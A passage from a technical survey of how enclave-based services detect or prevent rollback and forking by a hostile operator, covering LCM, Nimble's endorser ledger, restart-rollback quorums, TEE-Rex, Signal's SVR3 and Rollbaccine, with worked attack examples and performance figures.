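The histories therefore form a tree whose branches can separate but never rejoin. Alice's and Carol's histories share requests 1 to 3. If E answered Carol's next request and then another from Alice, Carol's request would be in both histories. The rule forbids this because Alice's history would have the payment of 300 before that request, while Carol's would have the payment of 100.

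Once the operator has separated two clients, it can never rejoin them without detection, so it has to keep both branches going for as long as both use the service.

If clients never communicate with each other, an untrusted server alone cannot give them much more than this. Cachin and colleagues describe a server that rolls back its memory to just before one client's last operation, then treats a second client as though that operation had never happened. No protocol lets either client detect this on its own. A stronger guarantee requires extra memory somewhere else. *Nimble*, by Angel, Basu and colleagues, provides full linearizability with the help of other enclaves.

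The early protocols did not use secure hardware, so clients had to check the server's work themselves. Cachin and colleagues calculated that with 10,000 users, the protocol of Mazières and Shasha would send about 380 megabytes for every operation, while their own version needed 40 kilobytes. LCM adds 45 bytes to a request and 46 to a reply, because its clients rely on the enclave to check results. The clients therefore have to trust the processor, and if an attacker breaks its protection, they have no independent way to check an answer.

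Cachin and colleagues also proved that in every fork-linearizable protocol for such storage, a client reading data must sometimes wait for another client to finish writing it. If the writer crashes, the reader cannot continue. LCM's enclave carries out the requests itself, one after another, so a crashed client does not block the others.

### Stable operations

The reply Alice receives shows that an instance accepted her payment, but she also needs to know whether her colleagues are on the same branch. LCM's stable sequence number gives her some evidence of this. An operation is stable with respect to another client once that client has completed a later operation in the same history. It is stable among a majority once this is true for more than half of the clients, counting the one that made the request.

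The enclave works out the stable sequence number from the clients' acknowledgements. Suppose the latest reply Alice has acknowledged is number 40, Bob's is 38 and Carol's is 12. Two of the three clients have confirmed the history up to at least 38, so the stable sequence number is 38.

Any two majorities of clients overlap, as ROTE's quorums do, so Alice's payment on E and Carol's payment on E′ could both become stable only if some client acknowledged replies from both branches. The check on each request prevents that, so the operations that are stable among a majority form a single, linearizable history. After the fork, Alice's and Bob's requests on E continue to become stable, but Carol is alone on E′, so the stable sequence number in her replies stays below 4. If four clients split two and two, nothing new becomes stable on either branch.

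Waiting for every client would give stronger assurance, but one lost phone would hold up everyone. LCM takes the majority rule from *Venus*, a system for checking cloud storage (Shraer, Cachin and colleagues, 2010). Venus counts only a core group of clients that are often online, so clients that rarely connect do not slow the others down.

Brandenburger and colleagues suggest that a client could wait for a critical operation to become stable before doing anything else. An application could go further and hold back each payment until it is stable. This would keep Carol's 100 in the account, preventing the attack rather than detecting it. But an honest payment would also have to wait until a colleague had used the account. Clients can shorten the wait by sending dummy requests at regular intervals.

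### Crashes and moves

LCM avoids the lockout that a crash can cause in systems that use a counter. If a client receives no reply in time, it resends the request, marked as a retry. If the enclave crashed before the operator saved the new state, the record in the old file still matches the client's, and the enclave carries out the request. If it crashed afterwards, its record is ahead of the client's, but because the request is marked as a retry, the enclave resends the stored result instead of treating the mismatch as an attack.

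Clients, however, must not lose their own records. If Bob restores his phone from last week's backup, his client will send an outdated number and hash. Under the published protocol, the enclave would treat this as an attack and halt, interrupting the service for everyone.

An enclave with LCM can also move to another machine without transferring a hardware counter. The original enclave attests the new one, passes it the key to the saved state, and stops serving requests. An administrator is needed only if the original machine has broken down. But the original enclave can still read its saved file, so a dishonest operator could restart it after the move and have instances running on two machines, which sealing would normally prevent. Clients detect this under the same conditions as any other fork.

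### The cost in speed

Brandenburger and colleagues tested LCM with a simple database on a desktop computer with SGX. Up to 32 simulated clients sent equal numbers of reads and writes. When the enclave handled requests in batches of up to 16, the database reached 0.72 to 0.98 times the throughput it had in SGX without LCM. Without batches, the range was 0.67 to 0.95. Moving the unprotected database into SGX had reduced throughput more, to between 0.42 and 0.78 times its original level.

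These figures come from runs in which the server did not wait for the saved state to reach the disk. A real service would have to wait. Otherwise, after a power cut, an honest machine might hold a file older than the replies its clients had already received, and the enclave would treat the file as a rollback. When the server forced each save onto the disk, LCM with batches had 25 to 29 percent lower throughput than SGX with batches, which is the better estimate for a service that must survive crashes.

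A database that used a monotonic counter for every request completed about 12 operations a second. LCM with batching was between 96 and 2,063 times as fast. Brandenburger and colleagues simulated the counter with a 60-millisecond delay, in line with what they had measured for Intel's counters on Windows.

### Branches that never meet

An operator who keeps Carol on E′ permanently never triggers the check. Briongos and colleagues describe attacks on in-memory databases that work this way. Brandenburger and colleagues acknowledge that clients cannot detect such a fork unless they communicate directly with each other.

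Carol can see that her payment is not becoming stable, but the reason may be innocent. *Fail-Aware Untrusted Storage* (Cachin, Keidar and Shraer, 2011) gives the example of two people in Europe who share a file with a colleague in America. When they see no changes from him, he may be asleep, or the server may be hiding his work.

Even when the enclave finds a mismatch, the clients might not learn of it. Suppose the operator sends Carol's request to E by mistake, and E halts. Any warning from E has to pass through the operator, who can discard it, restart E from its latest file, and deliver Carol's request to E′. Carol would notice only a delay. LCM still keeps the two branches separate, but the clients don't learn that there are two.

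Alice and Carol could find out by telephone whether they are on the same branch. If Alice says she has completed two requests since Carol's payment, the next reply to Carol should report the payment as stable, because Alice's second request acknowledged the reply to her first. If it does not, Alice and Carol are on different branches.

In Venus, clients compare histories automatically. When a client has seen nothing new from a member of the core group for a set time, it e-mails that member a signed summary of the latest history it knows. The recipient compares the summary with its own and warns the rest of the core group if the two conflict. The clients exchange e-mails only when they suspect a problem, so normal operations are no slower. Shraer and colleagues simulated a violation by the storage provider, and the clients detected it.

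*VCT* (2026) applies the same method to chatbot conversations. A user's devices exchange signed digests to check that the provider shows them all the same account history. The system must also distinguish a fork by the provider from a conversation that the user deliberately split into two versions.

LCM depends on clients that return and trust each other. Its clients share one key, so a dishonest client could read the others' messages and send requests in their names. A client working with the operator could also help hide a rollback by sending its old number and hash along with the old file. LCM therefore does not protect a PIN service from someone guessing PINs, because that person is the client. It is also unsuitable for software licences if the licensee controls the machine and all the clients.

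### Copies with the same history

LCM detects copies only when their histories differ. Suppose the operator passes every request to both E and E′, and the program always gives the same answer to the same request. Both instances then build the same chain of hashes, so the clients cannot tell whether one instance is running or two.

The operator has more to gain from cloning a program that uses random numbers. Wilde and colleagues point out that the operator can run clones of such a program and choose which answer to forward. The hash in LCM covers the request, its number and the client's name, but not the result, so two instances can produce different results with the same hash. Because the replies are encrypted, the operator needs some other clue to the results, such as the length of each reply. Adding the result to the hash would stop the operator from switching between the instances later,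 but the operator could still choose an answer, because the instance whose answer it discards never appears in any client's record.

A copy therefore goes undetected if nobody compares it with the original. The operator could start a hundred more copies from the file saved after request 3 and give them work from other sources. Alice, Bob and Carol's records would still match as long as none of the three received a reply from those copies.

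## An append-only ledger for enclaves (Nimble)

LCM reveals a fork only when a client from one branch reaches the other. Nimble, a cloud service that Angel and colleagues presented in 2023, instead has every instance of an enclave record its progress in a shared ledger, a numbered list that programs can add to but not shorten or change. The ledger accepts only one entry at each position. After a restart, an enclave requests the latest entry and compares it with its saved state.

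Nimble stores the complete ledgers in ordinary cloud storage, which the operator controls. A few small trusted programs called endorsers run inside TEEs on separate machines. For each ledger, an endorser keeps only the latest entry and its index in protected memory. It signs its answers with a key it generated at startup. Untrusted programs called coordinators carry messages between the applications, the storage and the endorsers.

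As in Memoir and LCM, each link covers everything before it:

*entry n = (Hash(entry n−1), data n)*

An endorser has no command for returning to an earlier entry, so the operator cannot use one to undo an update.

### Append and read_latest

Suppose the payment account's ledger is at index 7 with a balance of 300, and there are three endorsers, A, B and C. A customer asks to pay 100. The payment enclave records the new balance with an operation called append:

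1. The enclave signs the balance of 200 together with the ledger's name and the number 8, using a key that only this application holds. It sends the signed entry to a coordinator along with the expected index, 8.
2. The coordinator adds the entry to the ledger in cloud storage, then sends it to A, B and C.
3. Each endorser checks that the expected index is exactly one higher than the index in its memory. If so, it adds the entry to its chain, raises its index to 8 and signs the result.
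4. When two of the three endorsers have signed the same result, the coordinator combines their signatures into a receipt.
5. The enclave checks the receipt and releases the payment.

After a restart, the enclave retrieves the balance with read_latest:

1. It draws a nonce and sends it to a coordinator with the ledger's name.
2. Each endorser signs its latest entry, the index and the nonce.
3. The coordinator returns the entry and a receipt with matching signatures from a majority of the endorsers.
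4. The enclave checks that the receipt covers its nonce and that its own signature on the entry covers the same index. If either check fails, it halts.

The nonce prevents the operator from reusing last week's receipt. The endorsers do not check who wrote an entry, so the enclave's signature is needed to expose entries the operator made up. The signature also covers the entry's index, which stops the operator from copying the genuine entry with a balance of 300 from position 7 to position 9.

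An application with a lot of data can keep it in another storage service and put only a hash in the ledger. It first saves the new state with a sequence number, then appends the hash. If the power fails between the two steps, the saved state is one ahead of the ledger, and the restarted enclave completes the append. The hash also lets the enclave detect a different file with the same number, which it couldn't do with an ordinary counter.

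### Overlapping majorities

As with ROTE's quorums, any two majorities of endorsers overlap, so any two receipts share at least one signer. That endorser handles each ledger's requests one at a time and never returns to an earlier index. If endorsers A and B signed the entry at index 8, a later receipt needs a signature from A or B, and neither will sign index 7 as the latest. Nimble therefore provides linearizability whenever it produces a valid receipt, even if the operator runs everything outside the endorsers dishonestly.

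ROTE tolerates *f* machines whose protection an attacker has broken. Nimble sets *f* to zero, so a bare majority of endorsers is enough, but two majorities may share only one endorser, and that one could be broken. Angel and colleagues assume that TEEs work as intended and exclude physical attacks.

Nimble does not need ROTE's second round of messages, because a crashed endorser cannot return with old data. An endorser loses its key when it crashes. A new endorser on the same machine has a new key and does not count towards a majority until Nimble admits it.

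### Leaving availability to untrusted code

A service like this must be safe, meaning it never presents old data as the latest, and available, meaning it eventually answers. Protocols that guarantee both are complicated. Angel and colleagues point out that trusted code cannot guarantee availability against a hostile operator anyway, because the operator can switch off the machines. They therefore put only the safety checks inside the TEEs and let the coordinators keep the service running.

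For example, if C has missed entry 8, it refuses entry 9, so a coordinator first fetches entry 8 from storage and gives it to C. Reads can also get stuck during an append, because the endorsers may be at different indexes, so their signatures do not match. After several failed attempts, a coordinator attaches the read to the next append, so that each endorser answers both at the same point in the ledger. A mistake in either procedure could delay an answer but not produce a false receipt.

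Nimble has about 2,300 lines of trusted code, including a small program that checks receipts for an application. Angel and colleagues compare this with 1,100 lines for ROTE, 5,100 for Narrator and 55,500 for CCF, Microsoft's framework for running replicated services inside TEEs. The comparison is rough because the systems use different programming languages and Nimble's figure leaves out existing libraries. Nimble's main version runs its endorsers in confidential virtual machines, so customers also have to trust the operating system inside those machines.

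### Replacing the endorsers

Unlike ROTE and Narrator, Nimble has a procedure for replacing machines that fail or need maintenance. A coordinator replaces the whole set of endorsers in three phases.

Suppose X, Y and Z are to replace A, B and C. A and B have the payment account at index 8, but C missed the latest entry and is still at 7.

1. **Finalize.** The coordinator gives the old endorsers the public keys of X, Y and Z. Each old endorser signs a final statement containing its latest entries and the new keys, then erases its own signing key. The coordinator needs statements from a majority, say B and C.
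2. **Initialize.** The coordinator gives X, Y and Z a starting state. They accept it without checking it and sign a statement of what they received, but do not yet serve applications.
3. **Activate.** The coordinator gives each new endorser the final statements from a majority of the old set, matching statements from a majority of the new set, and any ledger entries missing from the old endorsers' states. The new endorser starts work only if adding those entries to each final state produces its own starting state.

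In this example, C's final state ends at 7, so the coordinator supplies entry 8 from storage. If a dishonest coordinator tried to start the new set at index 7, X, Y and Z would refuse, because B's final state contains entry 8 and the check allows the coordinator only to add entries. Finalizing A and C would not help either, because A also has entry 8, and every majority of the old set includes an endorser that signed the latest receipt.

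Erasing the keys stops the old set from continuing alongside the new one. Once B and C have erased theirs, A cannot produce a receipt alone. Someone who later breaks into a retired endorser will not find its signing key either. Each old endorser also issues a statement for only one successor set. If a coordinator sends it another request to finalize with different keys, it returns its original statement, so two successor sets cannot both obtain statements from a majority.

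Applications have to wait during the replacement. In tests on Microsoft's Azure cloud, it took about 0.8 seconds with 100,000 ledgers and 7.1 seconds with a million. The endorsers hold only the latest entry of each ledger, so replacing them required only 1.68 gigabytes of communication, even with a million ledgers. By comparison, *Chimera* notes that replacing a server that holds a whole application's state can mean transferring hundreds of gigabytes, which may take days.

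This procedure assumes that the old and new endorsers run the same code. If the provider has to fix a bug in that code, Angel and colleagues suggest that customers inspect the new version and decide whether to accept it. But nobody can prove that an attacker did not exploit the old version before the replacement.

### One identity for one Nimble

The operator could also try to start a second Nimble and pass it off as the first. To prevent this, Nimble has a public identity, a hash of the list of its first endorsers' public keys. The identity never changes, even after all those endorsers have retired. Every signature in a receipt covers both the identity and the list of current keys.

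If the operator starts another set of endorsers from scratch, the new endorsers generate different keys, which have a different hash. An enclave that has the first Nimble's identity will reject their receipts. The new endorsers can use the old identity only if they receive final statements from a majority of the previous set.

Fresh keys are essential to this. In Nimble, the signing key exists only in the memory of one running endorser, so a copy of the endorser has a different key. If endorsers sealed their signing keys to disk instead, the operator could restart one with its old key and empty memory, and feed it the ledger only up to index 7. The endorser could then sign index 7 as the latest, and its signature would be valid.

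Even if an enclave is offline for a year, it only has to keep the identity. When it comes back online, it requests the current keys and the endorsers' attestations from a coordinator, then checks the receipt against them.

But somebody has to give the enclave the right identity for Nimble, which Angel and colleagues assume is public knowledge. If the operator could give one instance the identity of a second Nimble, that instance would accept the second Nimble's receipts, and the account would fork as it would with two ROTE groups. The ledger's name needs the same protection, because the operator could otherwise start the account again in a new ledger. A developer could write both the identity and the name into the program file, which would make them part of the enclave's measurement.

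### Two clones at index 7

Suppose the operator starts two instances of the payment enclave, E and E′, from the same saved state, with the ledger at index 7 and a balance of 300. The following outcome is a deduction from Nimble's rules, not an experiment that Angel and colleagues report.

1. E and E′ each call read_latest with their own nonce. Both receive valid receipts for index 7, because 7 is the latest index.
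2. The operator gives E a request to pay 300 and E′ a request to pay 100. E prepares an entry with a balance of zero, and E′ prepares one with a balance of 200. Both entries have the expected index 8.
3. E's entry reaches A and B first. Both endorsers accept it, and E receives a receipt and pays out 300.
4. When E′'s entry arrives, A and B are already at index 8. They refuse it because the next index is 9, so E′ gets no receipt and makes no payment.
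5. Nimble's protocol tells an application to call read_latest after a failed append. E′ does so, loads the balance of zero, and refuses the request to pay 100.

The account has paid out 300 from a balance of 300. The expected index also prevents the lockout that an ordinary shared counter could cause, because a failed append changes nothing.

The operator could send E's entry to A and E′'s entry to B. Whichever entry C accepts then has a majority, and if C accepts neither, neither enclave gets a receipt. The operator could also change the expected index in E′'s request from 8 to 9. The endorsers would accept the entry at position 9, but E′ would reject a receipt for the wrong index. Any later read would find an entry at position 9 that was signed for position 8, and the enclave reading it would halt. This makes the account unusable but does not produce a second payment.

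Nimble thus keeps two histories from both entering the ledger, but two instances can still run at once. E and E′ both ran until they tried to append, and both held the account's keys and data. E′ could have carried out any computation that did not require a new entry. An instance that never appends can run indefinitely without leaving a trace in the ledger, even if it calls read_latest, because reads do not change the endorsers' state.

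After losing, E′ can also load entry 8, which brings it up to date, and then compete with E for entry 9. This is normal behaviour in Nimble, because Angel and colleagues intend the expected index partly for applications whose own threads write at the same time. A developer who wants only one instance could make the loser shut down, but the loser can detect the conflict only when it tries to write.

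Nimble solves the problem of outdated answers from a second copy if the program calls read_latest after each request arrives. Suppose a customer asks E′ for the balance, and E′ then calls read_latest. Even if the operator pauses E′ after that call while E makes a payment, the answer was correct at some moment while the customer was waiting, which is all linearizability requires. If E′ answers from memory without calling read_latest, its answer may be much older.

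### Losing a majority

If one of three endorsers crashes, the other two keep working while the provider prepares a replacement. If two are temporarily unreachable, Nimble stops until the connection returns. But if two have crashed and lost their memory, no majority remains to produce a receipt or a final statement, so the normal replacement procedure cannot work either.

Nimble then has to give up availability or safety. If it stays safe, applications can no longer use their ledgers, even though all the old entries may still be in cloud storage. The entries carry valid signatures, but nobody can prove which is the latest.

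To resume, customers must agree to start a new Nimble from a snapshot, a saved copy of the latest entries at some moment. Angel and colleagues suggest that customers regularly store snapshots somewhere they trust. After a disaster, the provider may have a newer snapshot, and the customer can check its receipts to confirm the entries are genuine. If that snapshot still lacks the last few updates, as it may, restarting from it is a rollback that the customer has approved.

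Customers without snapshots could accept the provider's, which Angel and colleagues think might be reasonable after a publicly known natural disaster. But a dishonest provider could cause the outage itself by stopping two endorsers, then offer an old snapshot. The old receipts would still be valid, so the customer would need other evidence to detect the rollback. The provider cannot impose the rollback on its own, however, because existing applications will reject the new Nimble instance's identity.

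Running endorsers in different data centres and replacing failed ones quickly both reduce the risk. The published implementation provides commands for adding and removing endorsers, but relies on a separate monitoring program to use them.

Administrators sometimes want to return to an earlier state even without a disaster, for example when a new software release crashes. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* criticises Nimble, Memoir, ROTE and Ariadne for treating every rollback as an attack. Its system, Rebound, lets an authorised person restore an earlier version and records the decision and its reason in a protected log. Such a log would matter for any limit on copies or uses, because an unrecorded restore from backup has the same effect as a rollback attack.

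### The formal proof

Angel and colleagues proved the safety of Nimble's core protocol in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They adapted a method from IronFleet, an earlier project on verified distributed systems. IronFleet dealt only with machines that crash, but the Nimble proof also had to cover coordinators and storage that return arbitrary answers.

The paper uses "core protocol" to mean the version with a fixed set of endorsers, so the machine-checked proof apparently does not cover replacing endorsers. For replacement, the paper gives a shorter argument based on overlapping majorities. The proofs also assume that the TEEs and the cryptography work.

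*Formally Verifying a Rollback-Prevention Protocol for TEEs* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2024) notes that the Nimble paper explains little of its verification process. It gives a detailed proof for the in-memory store in Engraft, which shares its two-round design with ROTE and Narrator. Wang and colleagues had to simplify the protocol first, for example by having a recovering machine read the others' memory directly. They also write that neither ROTE nor Narrator had been rigorously formally verified.

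### Speed

Angel and colleagues ran three endorsers in separate Azure availability zones, which are groups of data centres designed to fail independently of one another. With the ledgers in an in-memory database, Nimble handled about 50,000 reads or appends a second, and nine out of ten requests took less than 3.2 milliseconds. These are best-case figures, because the database had no backup copy and would have lost the ledgers in a crash.

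With Azure Table, a replicated storage service, Nimble still served about 50,000 reads a second at under 3 milliseconds, because endorsers hold the latest entries in memory. Append throughput fell because the storage service was the bottleneck. The paper's summary reports about 3,000 appends a second at 30 milliseconds, while its detailed results show about 2,600 a second, with typical times of 30 to 40 milliseconds and occasional delays of up to two seconds.

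These totals cover many ledgers at once. If each payment from a single account had to wait for the previous payment's receipt, the account could make only about 33 appends a second, at 30 milliseconds each. That rate is ample for counting PIN guesses but slow for a busy account.

Angel and colleagues also added Nimble to the Hadoop Distributed File System (HDFS), which stores files for large data analyses. This took three person-months and 1,689 lines of code. To reduce delays, their version appended to the ledger once for every 100 file operations. Most of the realistic workloads they tested ran about as fast as without Nimble, although some individual file operations were two to three times slower.

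With batching, an attacker who crashes the system can undo the operations since the last append without detection. At full speed, this exposes tens of milliseconds of operations, which may be acceptable for data analysis but not for a PIN service, where an attacker could gain dozens of guesses with every crash. Chu and colleagues repeated the HDFS test with an append for every operation, and write throughput fell below 100 operations a second. Their own system, Rollbaccine, was 208 times as fast, partly because it copies disk writes to a backup machine without signing each one. It also works with unmodified applications, but it has to run beneath the storage, so a customer who uses a cloud provider's storage service would need the provider to install it.

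### Use in 2026

There is no public sign that anyone runs Nimble as a production service. The code that Angel and colleagues released includes instructions for repeating their experiments and a small demonstration that runs on one computer. The Microsoft Research profile page of Srinath Setty, one of Nimble's designers, lists the 2023 paper but no successor. In *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign* (2026), Azure's chief technology officer, Mark Russinovich, lists Microsoft's confidential computing services but not Nimble. Microsoft could still be using Nimble inside another service without naming it.

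Other TEE-based ledgers are in use. *Chimera* names CCF, which runs on Azure, and Signal's PIN service. *Confidential Federated Computations* describes Google's own ledger, which controls how often an analysis can use people's data. Each analysis adds random noise to protect individuals, but an operator who forked the ledger could repeat the analysis and average the noise away.

Microsoft also uses a ledger alongside a limit on PIN guesses. Its Edge browser stores passkeys (login credentials that replace passwords), which users can unlock on a new device with a PIN. The service allows ten attempts and records each one in Azure Confidential Ledger (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft (2026) describes the ledger as part of the service's protected storage for account recovery. An auditor can use the record to find extra guesses afterwards, but the service can prevent them only if it checks the latest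 record before testing each PIN.

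## Servers that may themselves restart with old data

Nimble's endorsers keep nothing on disk, so an operator has no old file to give them. Many services cannot work that way, because their data does not fit in protected memory or has to survive a power cut. Their servers save to disk, so an operator can roll them back even though they are meant to detect rollbacks.

Services usually keep copies of their data on several servers to survive crashes. The standard protocols for this, such as Paxos and Raft, need 2*f* + 1 servers to tolerate *f* crashes. They assume that a restarted server still has everything it saved, but a hostile operator can break this assumption for any enclave that saves to disk.

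### How one server erases an accepted update

Suppose servers A, B and C each store the payment account's balance of 300, and an update counts as accepted once two of them have saved it.

1. A customer asks to pay 300. A and B save a balance of zero and confirm it, and the payment goes out. The message to C is late.
2. The operator restarts B with the file from before the payment.
3. The operator cuts off A and sends a second request to pay 300. B and C both report a balance of 300. They are a majority, so the account pays again.

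Before the restart, every majority included A or B, so the newer balance would have prevailed. Afterwards, B and C form a majority with no record of the payment. Under Raft, they could elect a leader, which would overwrite A's newer record.

Wang and colleagues list several systems, including CCF and Signal's first PIN service, whose designers assumed that a crash-tolerant protocol inside enclaves would withstand a hostile operator. Signal's service is a doubtful example, because Connell and colleagues write that it kept its data only in enclave memory.

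Designers can avoid the problem with a Byzantine protocol, which tolerates servers that behave arbitrarily. These protocols need 3*f* + 1 servers and exchange more messages. They also guard against many faults that an enclave cannot have, since even a rolled-back enclave follows its code.

### The restart-rollback model

*RR* (Dinis, Druschel and Rodrigues, 2023) proposes the restart-rollback model, which lies between the two. An enclave cannot detect whether its file is old, but it can detect that it has just restarted because its start-up code has run. In this model, a restarted server marks its answers as "suspicious" until it has compared its data with other servers' data. A reader that receives marked answers waits for more answers.

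The size of the group depends on two numbers that an administrator chooses. *F* is how many servers may be unreachable at once, and *MR* is how many an attacker may roll back. If one company runs four of the servers, *MR* should be at least four. A third number, *s*, is how many suspicious answers a reader has received, so it changes from one request to the next.

Let *N* be the number of servers and *WQ* the number that must save an update. After an update, up to *N* − *WQ* servers still have older data, and rollback may have added min(*s*, *MR*) more. A reader needs one answer beyond that total to be sure of reaching an up-to-date server:

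*RQ = N − WQ + min(s, MR) + 1*

An update must also reach more than *MR* servers, or the attacker could roll back every server that has it. Dinis and colleagues arrive at these sizes:

*N = max(MR, F) + F + 1*

*WQ = max(MR, F) + 1*

*RQ = F + min(s, MR) + 1*

With *MR* and *F* both set to one, the group has three servers, and a reader normally needs two answers. In the attack above, B's answer is suspicious, so the reader needs all three answers and learns from A that the balance is zero. If the operator keeps A cut off, the reader waits and the account pays out nothing.

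With *MR* = 4 and *F* = 2, there are seven servers. Five must save each update. If no server has restarted, a read needs only three answers, one fewer than an ordinary majority. Two groups of three may not overlap, so readers could see different values while an update is in progress. The protocol therefore marks a value as stable once enough servers have it, and a reader that finds an unmarked value makes further checks.

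Dinis and colleagues adapted two protocols to this model: Paxos, and an older protocol for a register, a single value that clients can read and overwrite. The Paxos version took 52 new or changed lines of code and the register version 283. In tests without restarts, both ran as fast as the crash-tolerant originals. They had 1.25 to 55 times the throughput of Byzantine protocols, depending heavily on what the service does. The advantage was largest for register writes, at about 110,000 a second against 2,000, and smallest for Paxos reads, at about 200,000 against 160,000.

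### A flaw in the recovery step

Dinis and colleagues published a proof that the register protocol is correct, but Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman found a sequence of events that breaks the protocol (*TEE Is Not a Healer*, 2025). With five servers, A to E, and *MR* and *F* both set to two, three servers must save each update, and three answers are enough for a read when none is suspicious.

1. A client writes a new balance of zero. A saves it and confirms. The messages to the other servers are late.
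2. The operator restarts A with its old file, which records 300.
3. A compares its data with B, D and E. None of them has restarted or received the update, so A concludes that 300 is current and stops marking its answers.
4. The late messages reach B and C, which save the zero and confirm. The client now has three confirmations, including A's from before the restart, and treats the update as accepted.
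5. A reader asks A, D and E. All three report 300, and no answer is suspicious.

The attack needed only one rollback, although the settings allow for two. A's confirmation had stopped being true by the time the client counted it. ROTE's second round of messages guards against the same attack. Keshavarzi and colleagues object that an honest update might never finish, because ROTE needs the same servers to answer twice in a row and nothing guarantees that they will.

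The paper's own protocol, TEE-Rex, gives each server an incarnation number that rises with every restart. A server cannot safely keep this number on its own disk, so the other servers store the highest number they have seen for it. Servers include these numbers in their confirmations. In the example, A's first confirmation carries the number 1. After restarting, A takes the number 2 and sends it to B, D and E. B's later confirmation shows that A is now at 2, so the client discards A's earlier confirmation and repeats its request.

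The speed measurements involved no restarts, so they still indicate how much the restart-rollback approach slows normal operation. But a service should not use the published register protocol without repairing the protocol's recovery step.

### How many servers are enough

Keshavarzi and colleagues also worked out the minimum number of servers that any protocol needs to provide a register. In their crash-restart-rollback model, a server is faulty if it stops for good, keeps crashing forever, or ever restarts with old data. At most *k* servers are faulty, and at most *r* of those are rolled back. Up to *b* other servers restart honestly and then stay up. A register that always gives correct answers, and always answers eventually, is possible if and only if the number of servers *n* satisfies

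*n ≥ 2k + min(b, r) + 1.*

If one server may be faulty and nobody can roll it back, three servers are enough, as with ordinary crashes. If the faulty server can be rolled back and an honest server may also restart, the minimum is four, the same as for a server that behaves arbitrarily. If honest servers never restart, three are enough even then, because the others can ignore any server that has restarted.

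Three servers fail in the middle case for the same reason that a single enclave cannot detect a rollback. Suppose B and C save an update while A is unreachable. C then restarts with old data and B becomes unreachable, so a reader hears only from A and C. In a second scenario, no update was ever written, B has broken down for good, and C has restarted with its latest data. The reader receives the same replies in both scenarios. Because B will never return in the second, the reader has to answer without it, and so it gives the wrong answer in the first.

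The restart-rollback model allows three servers here because it does not guarantee that a read will always finish. An owner can therefore run one fewer machine by accepting that the service may sometimes stop.

Adding servers can also remove the need to save to disk. With one faulty server that may be rolled back and up to two honest restarts, four servers are enough only if all of them save to disk, but five are enough even if none do.

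These limits assume that only a few servers are ever rolled back. TEE-Rex drops that assumption by keeping nothing on disk, so every restarted server rebuilds its data from the others. If at most *d* servers never return to stable operation after crashing and at most *c* crash at all, a register needs at least *d* + *c* + 1 servers, and TEE-Rex meets this minimum. It also keeps working if every server restarts at some point, provided *c* is greater than *d* and the restarts are at least 12 message delays apart. If all the servers lose power together, no server has data to share and the service stops permanently, but it never returns an old answer.

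A register alone cannot stop two instances of the payment enclave from forking the account, because the servers would accept a new balance from each. The protocol has to check the old value and replace it in a single step, as with Nimble's expected index. Dinis and colleagues use their version of Paxos for such updates.

### SVR3: no saved data and three clouds

Signal's third PIN service, SVR3, avoids rolled-back files by never saving user data to disk. Several enclaves in each cloud hold the guess counts and keys in memory, and a new server copies them from the existing ones. Connell and colleagues also wanted protection from an attacker with physical access who can replace parts of an enclave's encrypted memory with earlier contents. Against such an attacker, ordinary Raft allows unlimited guesses:

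1. The attacker guesses a PIN. Raft's leader records the guess as entry 8, and the other servers store it.
2. The attacker restores the leader's memory to its state before the guess and tries another PIN.
3. The leader sends this guess out as entry 8 too. The other servers identify an entry by its position and the leader's term of office, not by its content, so they accept it. The count has risen by one after two guesses.

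Signal's version of Raft adds a hash chain, so the other servers notice that the second entry 8 is different. It also requires larger quorums. With *m* servers, of which an attacker may roll back *s*, a quorum has

*⌊(m + s)/2⌋ + 1*

servers, where the brackets mean rounding down. Signal's production clusters have seven servers and set *s* to two, so a quorum is five. Any two quorums share at least three servers, one more than the attacker can roll back. Finally, a quorum must promise never to delete an entry before the entry takes effect. Connell and colleagues proved that an attacker within the limit cannot replace an entry that has taken effect, but the service may stop during an attack.

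SVR3 runs one such cluster on Intel SGX at Microsoft, one on AMD SEV-SNP at Google, and one on Nitro, Amazon's own kind of enclave, at Amazon. Each cluster holds a different key for every user. To recover the secret, the user's phone sends each cluster a disguised form of the PIN. The cluster combines the disguised PIN with the user's key and returns the result without learning the PIN. The phone needs all three results. The clusters cannot check whether a guess was right, so each one counts every use of a user's key and deletes the key after a set number of uses.

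The clusters do not share a count, so the total number of guesses depends on how many clusters each guess needs. If there are *n* clusters, each allows *u* uses and a guess needs *q* of them, the limit is

*⌊n × u / q⌋.*

If each of three clusters allows ten uses and recovery requires all three, an attacker gets ten guesses. If any two were enough, the attacker could spread guesses over different pairs and make 15. Signal requires all three, so someone who has broken into two of the clouds still faces the limit in the third, but nobody can recover a secret while one cloud is down. Most users keep the secret on their phones and can back it up again, so only those who lose their devices around the time a cluster fails would lose it.

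An operator can start a second cluster with the same code, but it begins empty, and a guess is useless without the user's key. An enclave passes its data only to an enclave with the same measurement, and adding a voting member requires a quorum. Even Signal cannot carry the data over when it updates its own software, so each user's app has to store the secret again on the new version. It takes about 90 days for all users to be moved over.

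Recovery takes about 365 milliseconds. In a test system sized for ten million users, the servers cost $0.0025 per user per year. When the paper appeared, Signal had rolled out part of SVR3 to millions of users and was still deploying the full system. The design suits PIN recovery because each user's data takes up little memory, about 185 bytes per server with 100 million users. Running a large database this way would be far more expensive.

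### Rollbaccine: protecting a virtual machine's whole disk

PostgreSQL, a widely used database, has 1.3 million lines of code, so rewriting it to use a ledger is hardly practical. Chu and colleagues built Rollbaccine for unmodified software. It works inside a confidential virtual machine's operating system, between the file system and the disk.

By default, one machine runs the application and a second holds a backup. Rollbaccine encrypts each block of data on its way to the disk, keeps a hash of it in protected memory, and sends the block to the backup. Waiting for the backup on every write would be slow, so Rollbaccine waits only on writes that the program has marked as needing to survive a crash, and copies the rest in the background. Programs already mark such writes for the operating system, because a disk may lose unmarked ones in a crash.

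After a crash, a machine running Rollbaccine gets the current hashes from the backup and checks its whole disk against them. It replaces any block that does not match, so the application can continue with current data. A counter could reveal the rollback but not repair the disk, so the machine would have to stop. Rollbaccine stops only if too few machines answer, since the operator may have rolled back all of them.

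An operator could also pretend that a machine had crashed, wait for the customer to start a replacement, and keep both running. Rollbaccine therefore gives every restarted machine a new identity and records the current members in CCF, so the backup ignores the old machine. But reads do not go through the backup, so the old machine could presumably keep serving them from its own disk until it next needed a write confirmed.

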